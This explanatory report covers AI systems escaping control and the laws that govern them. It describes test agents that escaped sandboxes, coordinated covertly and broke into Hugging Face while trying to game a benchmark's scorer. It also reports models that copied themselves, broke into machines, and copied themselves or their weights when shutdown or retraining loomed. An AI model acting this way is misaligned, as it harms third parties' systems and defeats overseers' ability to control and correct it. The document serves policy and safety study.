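# AI safety laws and systems that replicate or escape control: what governments say and what binds

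## The systems and the kinds of rule in question

AI safety law consists of the rules states use to try to limit harm from artificial intelligence. A small part of it concerns AI systems that escape the control of the people who run them, whether by breaking out of a test, entering other people's computers or setting up copies of themselves that nobody can switch off. Governments say that AI must remain under human control, but few have rules that oblige developers to keep it there, and fewer still have rules that would apply to a system already running on machines the developer does not own.

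### Models, weights and agents

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Capability is hard to measure in advance, so laws usually identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations by a computer).

Training produces a very large collection of numbers, the model's weights, stored in files that people can copy. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model, with or without the developer's permission. Many companies therefore keep the weights on servers they control and let customers send requests to the model there. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the weights, so that anyone can download, alter and run it. Nobody can undo the release, because people keep the copies they have downloaded.

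An AI agent is a model connected to tools so that it can carry out many steps by itself, such as running code or using websites. The model produces text, and a surrounding program runs some of that text as commands and feeds the results back to the model, which then produces the next command. One set of model weights can drive thousands of agents at once, each with its own task. An agent can also issue commands to a machine in one country while the model runs in a data centre in another.

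### Four events that go by the name of escape

Developers run risky tests in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that limits what an agent can reach. An agent that gets past those limits has escaped its test environment. But its weights have not moved, and the developer can still stop it by ending the run.

An agent that attacks other systems commits an intrusion. It may have to escape a sandbox first, but an agent whose operator gave it internet access could attack them without escaping.

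Self-exfiltration means that a model copies its own weights out of its developer's systems. The copied file does nothing unless a computer runs it.

An AI system replicates when it sets up another working copy of itself, on the same machine or a different one, without a person carrying out the steps. To keep itself running, the copy needs hardware, which it must pay for or steal, and a way to resume when somebody turns a machine off.

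These events need not happen in order. For example, an open-weight model can be copied without self-exfiltration because its weights are already public. The important change for the law comes when working weights exist outside the developer's systems. An order to the developer to stop the model would work only until then, because afterwards the developer could fully comply and the copy would keep running.

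Loss of control, a broader term, means that an AI system acts outside human control and that regaining control is very hard or impossible. Individual laws define it more narrowly or widely, so the same event can count as loss of control under one statute but not another.

### From speech to enforced order

A binding rule is one that a public authority or court can enforce against someone who has not agreed to it. Much of what governments and companies have written about AI is not binding in this sense. The table takes one demand, that developers keep test agents inside their sandboxes, and shows the forms it could take.

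| Form | What it looks like | What follows if a developer ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | A minister says that developers must contain their test agents. | Nothing in law. |
| Voluntary pledge | Developers promise to do so. | Criticism, as a rule; the developer can usually rewrite or drop the promise. |
| Code of practice | Companies choose to sign a detailed text on how to do so. | No penalty for breaking the code as such, though a statute can give the code weight: the EU AI Act lets companies rely on one to show that they comply. |
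| Executive order | A head of government instructs officials to press for containment. | The order binds the officials; it reaches companies only through powers that existing law provides, and a successor can revoke it. |
| Statute | A legislature imposes the duty on every developer the text covers. | An authority can investigate and seek the penalties in the text. |
| Enforced order | A regulator or court tells a named developer to do a particular thing. | Fines or other sanctions against that developer. |

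Full binding force begins with the statute. A bill is a draft statute and binds nobody, and an allegation in a lawsuit establishes nothing until a court rules on it. A statute can be legally binding for years without any authority applying it to anyone, so the enforced order has its own row.

### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

The first of three cases for testing the rules is real. In early July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was measuring how well its models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve hidden data called the flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that block such work in its commercial products. It ran the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access.

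The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, and a research model that it kept for internal use. The research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 agent transcripts. Because the transcripts were so numerous and long, the investigators had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents, which made errors.

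A large part of the test had no known solution. In its technical report of 26 August 2026, OpenAI counted 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat.

The sandboxes shared one opening, a service that OpenAI hosted to let agents install software packages. Agents had been misusing it for weeks. In May they began leaving one another notes in it, and on 26 May they used it to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this at the time. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' traffic took the service down. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the flaw it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. A day later agents reached the internet again through a previously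 unknown flaw in the same service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents this history as a series of warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says, more mildly, that with hindsight some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

On the evening of 8 July one agent set up a new message board inside the package service. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack that followed on Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models and datasets. On 10 July an agent found 14 working credentials of Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them to the board. On 11 July agents uploaded a malicious dataset that extracted secrets from the platform's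 servers, and later that day they ran their own commands on those servers. Less than 13 hours after gaining a foothold on one machine, they had administrator-level access across several clusters. By OpenAI's count, they executed code on 41 of the platform's dataset servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face as saying that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to be related to the test.

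The investigators' accounts differ somewhat on why the agents broke in, but in both, no person ordered the attack. OpenAI (2026), in its first statement, said that the models had tried to get the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. Many could already compute the flag by a shortcut, but in their logged reasoning they assumed that the scorer would reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved the agents' results.

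Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using an AI-assisted system that sorts security signals, and cut the agents off on 13 July. A large share of the runs had already ended at the same moment, around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack and that the company had informed law enforcement. Hugging Face did not yet know whose model had been used. OpenAI apparently did not know either, and contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

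OpenAI's first useful alert, on 19 July, was about agents that were by then breaking into its own research systems, not about the attack on Hugging Face. While following up on 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI had taken twelve days from the agents' return to the internet to connect them with the attack. It told the public on 21 July.

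The published accounts give different lengths for the episode. According to the 16 July disclosure, the attacker moved through the clusters "over a weekend", which would be 11 and 12 July. A later technical timeline from Hugging Face describes roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure, but covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July, some four and a half days. OpenAI dates the compromise to 11–13 July and the escape from the sandbox to 8 July. Most of these differences disappear if preparation is counted separately from intrusion, because the agents spent 9 and 10 July gathering access on other services. The difference could still matter if a law's reporting deadline runs from the start of an incident or from its discovery.

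### What kind of event it was

The breach was an escape and an intrusion. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face reports that a model copied its own weights. OpenAI's technical report gives a fairly detailed account of what the agents took, which includes credentials, benchmark data and source code but not weights. But OpenAI does not say that it checked for such copying and ruled it out, and the remit of Wijk and colleagues did not cover the extent of the compromise. This leaves a gap in the evidence, though probably a small one. On 19 July agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and read 956 stored secrets, and OpenAI does not say whether any of them could have led to access to the weights.

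Some details of the case sound like replication but are not. Hugging Face's disclosure uses the phrase "self-migrating command-and-control" to describe the channel through which the agents sent instructions. The agents left a small script on the platform's servers that fetched commands from a public dataset, while the models kept running at OpenAI. The number of agents on the board grew because OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July. Schneier asks how the case differs from the Morris worm, the 1988 program that got out of an experiment and spread across the early internet. One difference is that the worm copied itself from machine to machine.

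The agents' work did outlast individual agents. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a later one with the same task and a larger budget. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model recovered a signing key and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping one run, or even one model, would not have erased that work.

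Whether the episode was also a loss of control depends on how strictly the term is defined. The agents acted outside anyone's control for days, but the breach falls short of a strict definition because OpenAI still held the weights and the hardware and could end the runs once it understood what was happening. It still came close. OpenAI had already tried to close the way out once, and the fix held for about two days. After the July alert, it reported shutting down the research model's whole family by 23 July, then found one more version and shut that down on 29 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot".

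On 21 July, OpenAI described the stronger model as "pre-release", but a week later it corrected this, saying the model was a research prototype that it had never intended to release. The correction matters legally because many duties under the EU AI Act depend on a model being placed on the market, and a research prototype may never be. Placing a model on the market means making it commercially available in the EU for the first time.

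### Two hypothetical cases

The other two cases are invented, to try the rules on events that the July breach did not include.

In the first hypothetical, a frontier model copies its weights out of its developer's systems, rents servers in three countries under false customer details and starts a working copy on each. Laboratory experiments have tested parts of this sequence. Each hosting company sees a customer who pays on time, and when one company closes an account, the remaining copies rent a replacement elsewhere. The developer is known and wants to help, but it can switch off only the original.

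In the second hypothetical, somebody downloads an open-weight model and alters it to search for poorly protected machines and install itself on them, and it spreads. Nobody can establish who altered it, and nobody operates the copies any longer. The model did not have to steal its weights, because the original developer had published them, and the developer did nothing more than that. The authorities can find out which model it is and who trained it, but there is no operator they could give an order to.

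## What AI replication takes and what has been shown

To spread without human help, an AI system would need its own weights, rented or stolen hardware, a working installation on that hardware, and enough copies to survive attempts to remove them. METR described this danger in 2024 in its rogue replication threat model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as a distinct class of threat in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown.

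Researchers have tested most of these requirements, but rarely more than two or three at once, and they have usually supplied the rest themselves. The meaning of a success rate therefore depends on how much the experiment left for the AI system to do.

### Tests of separate skills

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published RepliBench in 2025 to measure the skills needed for replication separately. Its tasks fall into four groups: obtaining resources, copying model weights out, deploying them onto a computer and persisting there. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families, where a task counted as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026)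 count the benchmark as weak evidence against replication, because the models fell short of what the whole process would require.

The two readings are compatible, since AISI scored the tasks separately and never ran them as one process. A system that completed each of four stages half the time would complete all four in a row in only about 6% of attempts. Counting the best of ten tries also overstates how well a system would do in practice, where it might get only one, for example because a failed break-in alerts the defender.

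The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models' success rate on its self-replication evaluations rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. AISI describes the tasks as simplified and withholds details of high-risk tests to prevent misuse, so outsiders cannot judge how closely the tasks resemble real self-replication. The 60% is a success rate on selected tasks, not the probability that a model could escape and survive. The increase is more informative than the 60% figure itself, and it covers only models released up to October 2025.

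### Copying onto a prepared machine

Two studies from Fudan University in Shanghai tested the copying process from start to finish. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (December 2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues connected two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, to a program that let them run commands. They told each model to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device" and counted a trial as a success if a separate copy was running at the end and could do what the original did. Qwen succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama in five.

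Neither model ever refused. In three trials, Llama failed to identify the components a copy needed. It started a dummy server and treated that as the copy's model in some of its failed trials. In another failed trial, a system diagnosed a possible conflict between two programs over a network port and killed the process running its own model.

The instruction specified the "local device", and the copy appeared on the machine where the original was running. That machine already held the weights and the agent's code, and its eight data-centre GPUs (the processors that run large models) were enough for two full copies at once. The researchers had first used two ordinary machines on a local network, and say that a copy ran successfully on the second. They then moved to one isolated machine for security.

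In the same study's demonstration of shutdown avoidance, the researchers inserted code that detected the shutdown signal and instructed the system to replicate, and the system copied itself before the termination took effect. In another demonstration, a copy made a further copy, again because the original prompt included an instruction to do so. Both are evidence that the models could carry out such instructions, but they provide little evidence about whether the models would do so unasked.

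In a larger study in March 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues ran 32 models ten times each. Eleven succeeded at least once, and the two best succeeded in 70% of trials. A model with about 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in 30%. Success tended to rise with a model's score on a general capability test (correlation 0.69).

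This time the copy had to run in a separate container, an isolated environment that behaves much like another computer. The agent obtained the container by logging in to a mock cloud service with credentials that the researchers had put in its instructions. They had also left some necessary software off the installation list, so the agent had to do some real problem-solving to notice what was missing and find it. But every container was on the same physical server. The test also didn't cover gaining access to a device, because the study defines replication as making a copy on one the system already "has access to".

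Pan and colleagues contrast their results with those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had tested their own stronger models and rated the risk as low. They argue that the companies' tests failed to draw out what the models could do, and complain that the companies published too little about the agent programs they used. Differences in agent programs may well explain part of the gap, because a better program can raise the same model's score considerably. Another part probably comes from differences in the first step of the tests. According to Pan and colleagues' comparison, OpenAI's test involved a Bitcoin wallet and DeepMind's a login to Google's cloud, whereas the Fudan agents used a password they had been given.

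### Breaking into the next machine

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested replication that required a break-in, which earlier tests had left out. Their agent started on a machine that held the weights of an open-weight model. It had to break into a second machine, copy the weights and the agent program to it, and start a model there that answered queries. The researchers had built the second machine themselves, with a single weakness that was easy to exploit. They ran more than 1,000 experiments.

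Some models refused the task in many runs, and the published success rates exclude those runs. The table gives the rates with and without the refusals for a selection of the models.

| Model running the agent | Weights it copied | Successes | Rate without refusals | Rate over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 4 | 13% | 13% |
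| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 12 | 33% | 15% |

Only the Qwen rows show a model copying itself. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 81%, runs on servers its developer controls and had no access to its own weights, so it installed a working copy of Qwen instead. Its score measures the skill that replication would need, not replication in the strict sense. Scores on that skill rose from 6% to 81% between two Claude models released nine months apart.

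Because the targets were so weak, the main obstacle came after the break-in. The largest Qwen model took full control of the target in 64% of the runs it did not refuse, but produced a working copy in only 19%. Many runs failed when the agent handed the copying over to a second agent. Air and colleagues attribute the failures after that handover mostly to overfull context windows (the limited amount of text a model can handle at once) and file transfers that timed out. Better agent programs could fix both problems, so success rates may rise.

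The researchers also let copies attack further machines. A copy of the largest Qwen model produced a working copy of its own in 9% of runs, and a copy from the next generation did so in 6%. Copies could spread even at these rates if each one produced more than one successor, on average, before somebody removed it. At 6%, a copy would need about 17 attempts to produce one successor. Each successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so 17 attempts might fit into a day, provided the copy kept finding machines as vulnerable as those in the laboratory.

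In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a server in Canada and copied itself in turn to servers in the United States, Finland and India. It received one instruction at the start, and no human intervened during the 2 hours and 41 minutes the chain took. The researchers ended the experiment while the last copy was still working. They had rented the servers, fitted them with suitable GPUs, installed the weak applications and set up each machine so that the agent could find the next one. Qwen therefore did not have to find or rent its own servers, unlike the model in the first hypothetical case.

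### Why the open internet is harder

The hardest step these experiments left out is probably finding a server to copy to. Few internet-facing servers have GPUs large enough for a capable model, and the model would have to find one that was also poorly defended. Air and colleagues call this the likely main bottleneck outside the laboratory, but they did not test it. Their targets also lacked the firewalls, rate limits and intrusion detection that real companies use. The login details an agent needed to take over the whole machine were stored where real applications rarely keep them.

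Stealing a frontier model's weights is also largely untested. In every end-to-end experiment, the weights were on a machine the agent already controlled, so it did not have to get them past a developer's security. RepliBench includes tasks on copying weights out, but only as separate exercises. The problem hardly exists for open-weight models, because their weights are available to download. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, the agent decided, without anyone suggesting it, to download the model from Hugging Face instead of copying it from the first machine.

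An AI system could in principle replicate by training a successor instead of copying its weights. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tested this with small language models that trained new models on samples of their own output. The paper also tested models that copied their weights with random changes. The small models could reproduce and evolve, and selection improved them. Hintze judges that reproduction by teaching is technically and economically infeasible for large models for now. A frontier model would therefore still need its original weights file to leave its developer's servers.

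None of the end-to-end experiments required a system to pay for the machines it ran on. The Fudan agents were given machines, and the Palisade agents took theirs. A system that rented servers would need an income or stolen payment details that kept working, and accounts that passed a hosting company's checks. RepliBench tests some of the skills needed to obtain resources, but not whether a system could keep paying its bills.

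Tests of persistence have been the least realistic. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment on whether an agent replicates itself when threatened by an automated process that periodically scales down its services to free up resources. Such a process is easier to evade than human staff, who would look for other copies after finding one, change passwords and close the weakness the agent had used.

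How well real defenders would do is uncertain. Large file transfers and heavy GPU use can reveal a copy, but legitimate AI work looks much the same. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 industry figure that the median company takes ten days to detect an intrusion, during which a copy could make many attempts. Hugging Face took about two days in July 2026, though its AI-assisted monitoring may have made it unusually well prepared.

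Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative", their lowest grade. They looked at RepliBench and the 2025 Fudan study, which point in opposite directions, and found that neither showed sustained replication against realistic obstacles. The grade describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of replication. Their search for studies ended in August 2025, before the Palisade experiments. Those experiments strengthen the case that a model can break in and copy itself without help, but they add little evidence about whether it could survive afterward.

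Uuk and colleagues note that responsible researchers may be unable to test the most dangerous properties under sufficiently realistic conditions. For example, nobody should release a self-copying agent on the internet to see how long it lasts. The lack of a successful demonstration on the internet is therefore only weak evidence that current systems would fail there.

Replication is also only one route to loss of control. Uuk and colleagues, following the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review, distinguish active loss of control, where a system circumvents or opposes oversight, from passive loss of control, where people hand over decisions until they can no longer check them. A copy running on stolen servers would be an active case. In *Signals in the Noise* (June 2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues judged that an agent able to escape and acquire resources by itself would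 need capabilities that current systems had not fully demonstrated, though the gap was narrowing rapidly. They then knew of no confirmed loss of control in the real world.

### Whether models try to copy themselves

In most of these experiments the researchers told the model to replicate, so they tested its ability to do so rather than its inclination. AISI reported in December 2025 that there was no evidence yet of models attempting to replicate spontaneously.

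Other researchers have prompted replication indirectly. Air and colleagues cite Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then took the opportunity to copy out its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. Air and colleagues also cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who gave models access to a cluster of servers, put them under operational pressure, and found that over half tried to replicate. Pan and colleagues report successful runs in which a system working on an unrelated task found signs that people meant to shut it down and copied itself first.

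These results are hard to generalise to ordinary use, because researchers designed the situations to bring out the behaviour. They do suggest that a model can behave this way without any lasting wish to survive. An agent told to keep a service running might start more copies of itself because that helps with the task. Similarly, the agents in the Hugging Face breach attacked another company while trying to pass a test.

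A person could also supply the intention. Criminals and state-backed groups already use self-spreading malware, and Air and colleagues expect them to have reasons to add an AI agent that can look for new weaknesses as it spreads. They would not need to steal a frontier model, because the Qwen models and the agent programs that ran them are public. The altered open-weight model in the second hypothetical case could start this way and continue after its operator disappeared.

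### Spreading code and spreading the model

The incidents reported in July 2026 add evidence from outside the laboratory, though not of replication. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. One model, Mythos 5, made a malicious software package (a bundle of code for other programmers to install) that ran on 15 systems. Those systems could run the code without holding any part of the model.

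AISI's figures from the same month show 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. This is evidence of how often agents overstep their instructions, which matters for whether they would be inclined to replicate. But an unsanctioned action need not involve copying anything, so the count is not a rate of attempted replication.

Several things can spread from machine to machine. Ordinary malicious code is small and runs on almost any computer, but it does only what its author wrote. Text can also spread. Air and colleagues describe a prompt, built by Cohen and colleagues (2024), that passed from one AI application to another without copying the models. An agent program is also small, and it can spread while sending all its requests to a model on a company's servers. It needs a working account there and stops when the company cuts the account off. Only a copy that includes the model's weights and has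 a machine to run them can keep running without the company.

Bollinger and colleagues think this independence is becoming less important. The best models now rely heavily on reasoning at length each time they answer, which takes a lot of computation, and a few cloud providers supply it. A rogue agent might gain more from access to a strong model on those servers than from a stolen file it could barely run. Its traffic would also have to pass through those companies, which Bollinger and colleagues consider the most reliable place to detect the agent.

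This holds best for an agent that needs a frontier model. The companies would see nothing from a smaller open-weight model running on a captured machine, because it sends no such requests.

### How much hardware a copy needs

Multiplying the number of parameters by the space each one occupies gives a rough estimate of a model's size. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so a model with a billion parameters takes up 2 GB. Compressing the weights to 8 or 4 bits each cuts this to 1 GB or 0.5 GB, but usually reduces quality somewhat.

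The large model in the table is DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists it at 671 billion parameters. The small model is Qwen3.6-27B, which made the four-country chain. The GPU counts assume 80 GB of memory per GPU, the same as the data-centre GPUs in Air and colleagues' experiments. The counts cover only the weights, and a running model needs some more memory for the text it is working on.

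| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 671 billion | 27 billion |
| Weights at 16 bits | 1,342 GB, 17 GPUs | 54 GB, 1 GPU |
| Weights at 8 bits | 671 GB, 9 GPUs | 27 GB, 1 GPU |
| Weights at 4 bits | 336 GB, 5 GPUs | 14 GB, 1 GPU |
| Time to copy the 8-bit weights at 1 gigabit per second | About 90 minutes | About 4 minutes |

The method fits the one case where Air and colleagues give the file size. Their 122-billion-parameter model took up about 119 GB, close to one byte per parameter, and ran on two 80 GB GPUs.

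DeepSeek-V3.2 uses only 37 billion of its parameters to produce each piece of text. This saves computation but very little memory, because the model may need any of the other parameters for the next piece. A computer can keep parts of a model in ordinary memory or on disk, but the model then runs much more slowly, which seriously handicaps an agent that has to take hundreds of steps.

Larger models cost more to run on rented GPUs. Air and colleagues put the rent for one older data-centre GPU, enough for the small model, Qwen3.6-27B, at $1–2 an hour, and for a pair of newer ones at $5–8. At those prices, a copy of Qwen3.6-27B would cost roughly $730 to $1,460 a month. Nine of the newer GPUs for DeepSeek-V3.2 would cost about $16,000 to $26,000 a month. A system that spread by renting GPUs would have to pay the rent for every copy.

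Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not usually publish the size of their best models, so outsiders cannot do the same calculation for them. If those models are at least as large as the biggest open-weight ones, a stolen copy could run at a useful speed only on servers with many GPUs, which are mostly in data centres. The small model would fit on a high-end gaming PC at 4-bit precision.

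## Which government commitments are binding law

In November 2023, at a summit in England, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which lists "unintended issues of control" among the risks of frontier AI. The signatories included the United States, China, Japan and South Korea. The declaration committed governments to research and further talks but imposed no duties on developers. Several signatories have since passed AI laws. Depending on the law, a regulator can respond to a developer's violation with anything from a letter of advice to a fine of hundreds of millions of euros.

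### Ten instruments compared

The table shows the position in early December 2026. If a law has several levels of fine, the table gives the highest one relevant to a frontier model developer.

| Instrument | Jurisdiction | Legal status | In force | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Union | Statute | August 2024; duties on general-purpose models from 2 August 2025, fines for breaching them from 2 August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
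| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | European Union | Voluntary code under the Act | Published 10 July 2025 | None for the code itself | None |
| SB 53 | California | Statute | 1 January 2026 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | New York | Statute, amended in 2026 | Main duties from 1 January 2027 | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
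| SB 315 | Illinois | Statute by July 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| AI Basic Act | South Korea | Statute | 22 January 2026 | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended | China | Statute | Amendments from 1 January 2026 | Cyberspace Administration of China, police and other departments | 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), but none for the article on AI |
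| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | China | Guidance | Published September 2025 | None | None |
| AI Promotion Act | Japan | Statute without penalties | Fully from 1 September 2025 | None; the government can investigate and advise | None |
| Framework Convention on AI | Council of Europe and other signatories | Treaty between states | Three months or so after five ratifications, three of them by Council members | None; a conference of the parties reviews progress | None |

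The EU AI Act took effect in stages. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until a year after their duties began, and models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The latest amendment, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but did not change the dates for general-purpose models. The fine of 7% of turnover that press reports often cite as the Act's maximum is for banned practices such as social scoring.

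A company that refused to sign the code of practice, as Meta did, has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

New York's AI safety law was still some weeks from taking effect in early December 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to bring it closer to California's law. Only the Illinois law requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Illinois's governor had not yet signed the bill, SB 315, when the firm wrote in June, but by late July the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office listed it among existing state statutes.

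The maximum penalties differ by several orders of magnitude. The EU's limit of 3% of worldwide turnover comes to €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. California's limit is $1 million per violation, however rich the company is. South Korea's is about the price of a small car, and a developer that neglects its safety duties can be fined only if it ignores a ministry order to correct the problem. The government has also promised a grace period of at least a year, lasting into 2027, before it imposes any fines.

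Japan's parliament passed an AI statute that is barely binding. Companies must cooperate with the government's AI policy, and officials can investigate harmful cases and issue guidance, but no authority can fine a company for refusing. The law's main purpose is to promote AI research and use, and the government relies on companies to follow its advice voluntarily.

The last instrument in the table is a convention from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. It opened for signature in September 2024. A developer cannot breach it because it binds only states that ratify it, and those states would still need domestic laws to bind companies.

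### The United States: an accord and an order

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the one-page text, each company will monitor its own models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of all this. The promise most relevant to the Hugging Face breach, quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, is that the companies will ensure their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

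The accord is not legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* (2026) reports, though Trump called it "morally binding". If a signatory's test agents broke into another company, the signatory would have broken its commitment, but that breach of the accord would have no legal consequences. Each company also picks its own auditor, because the text doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a standard testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

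A public promise can still have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against a company that deceives customers about its practices. But general commitments would be weak evidence in such a case, and the FTC would have to show deception, which is harder than showing that a model escaped.

The signatories accepted that lawmakers might later turn these steps into law. Congress had passed no statute on frontier model safety by early December 2026. General laws, such as those on computer crime, still apply to AI companies, but the only binding American rules written for frontier developers are state laws. For the past year the White House has been trying to get rid of state AI laws it considers burdensome.

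In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). That December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directs the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also makes states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the money in a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme.

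The order cannot repeal a state law. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, argues that the president has no authority to do so, and Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) covers his objections to each later federal move. In one such move, in July 2026, the FTC voted to seek comment on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override a state law, such as Colorado's AI Act, wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt, or override, state law. Butler seems to be right about the order at least, since it leaves the decision on any particular state law to the courts.

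It has still had effects, mainly through pressure on legislators. Virginia's lawmakers held back on AI bills in 2026 partly because of the threat to broadband money, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). They did so even though the Commerce Department had missed its 90-day deadline for naming the laws it considers onerous. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed safety duties for frontier developers much like California's. His bill cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate after the White House wrote to the Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the "unfixable" bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

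Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it and before any court had ruled. EPIC complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements. The pressure has not worked everywhere, since California kept SB 53 in force throughout and Illinois passed its own frontier AI law.

### The FRONTIER Act: floor or ceiling

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the closest attempt yet at a federal statute on frontier AI. Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican, California) and Lori Trahan (Democrat, Massachusetts) introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. It would cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The larger developers would have to publish safety plans and undergo annual audits, and civil penalties could reach $1 million per violation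 per day. The bill would also give the Commerce Department emergency powers over dangerous models.

The main dispute is over how a federal law would affect state law. A federal ceiling stops states from requiring more than the federal rule does, while a floor lets them. For example, if federal law required an audit every year and a state required one every six months, the state's rule would be void under a ceiling. Under a floor, developers in that state would have to meet the six-month schedule.

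The sponsors' first version, a 269-page discussion draft of June 2026 called the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model. DLA Piper notes that "development" covered everything a developer does before deployment. The ban would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it, and states could still have regulated how people use AI. According to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the draft would have "federalized" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, replacing them with national requirements. In a letter opposing the ban, 203 state legislators from 42 states warned that technology companies would use it in court against other state laws.

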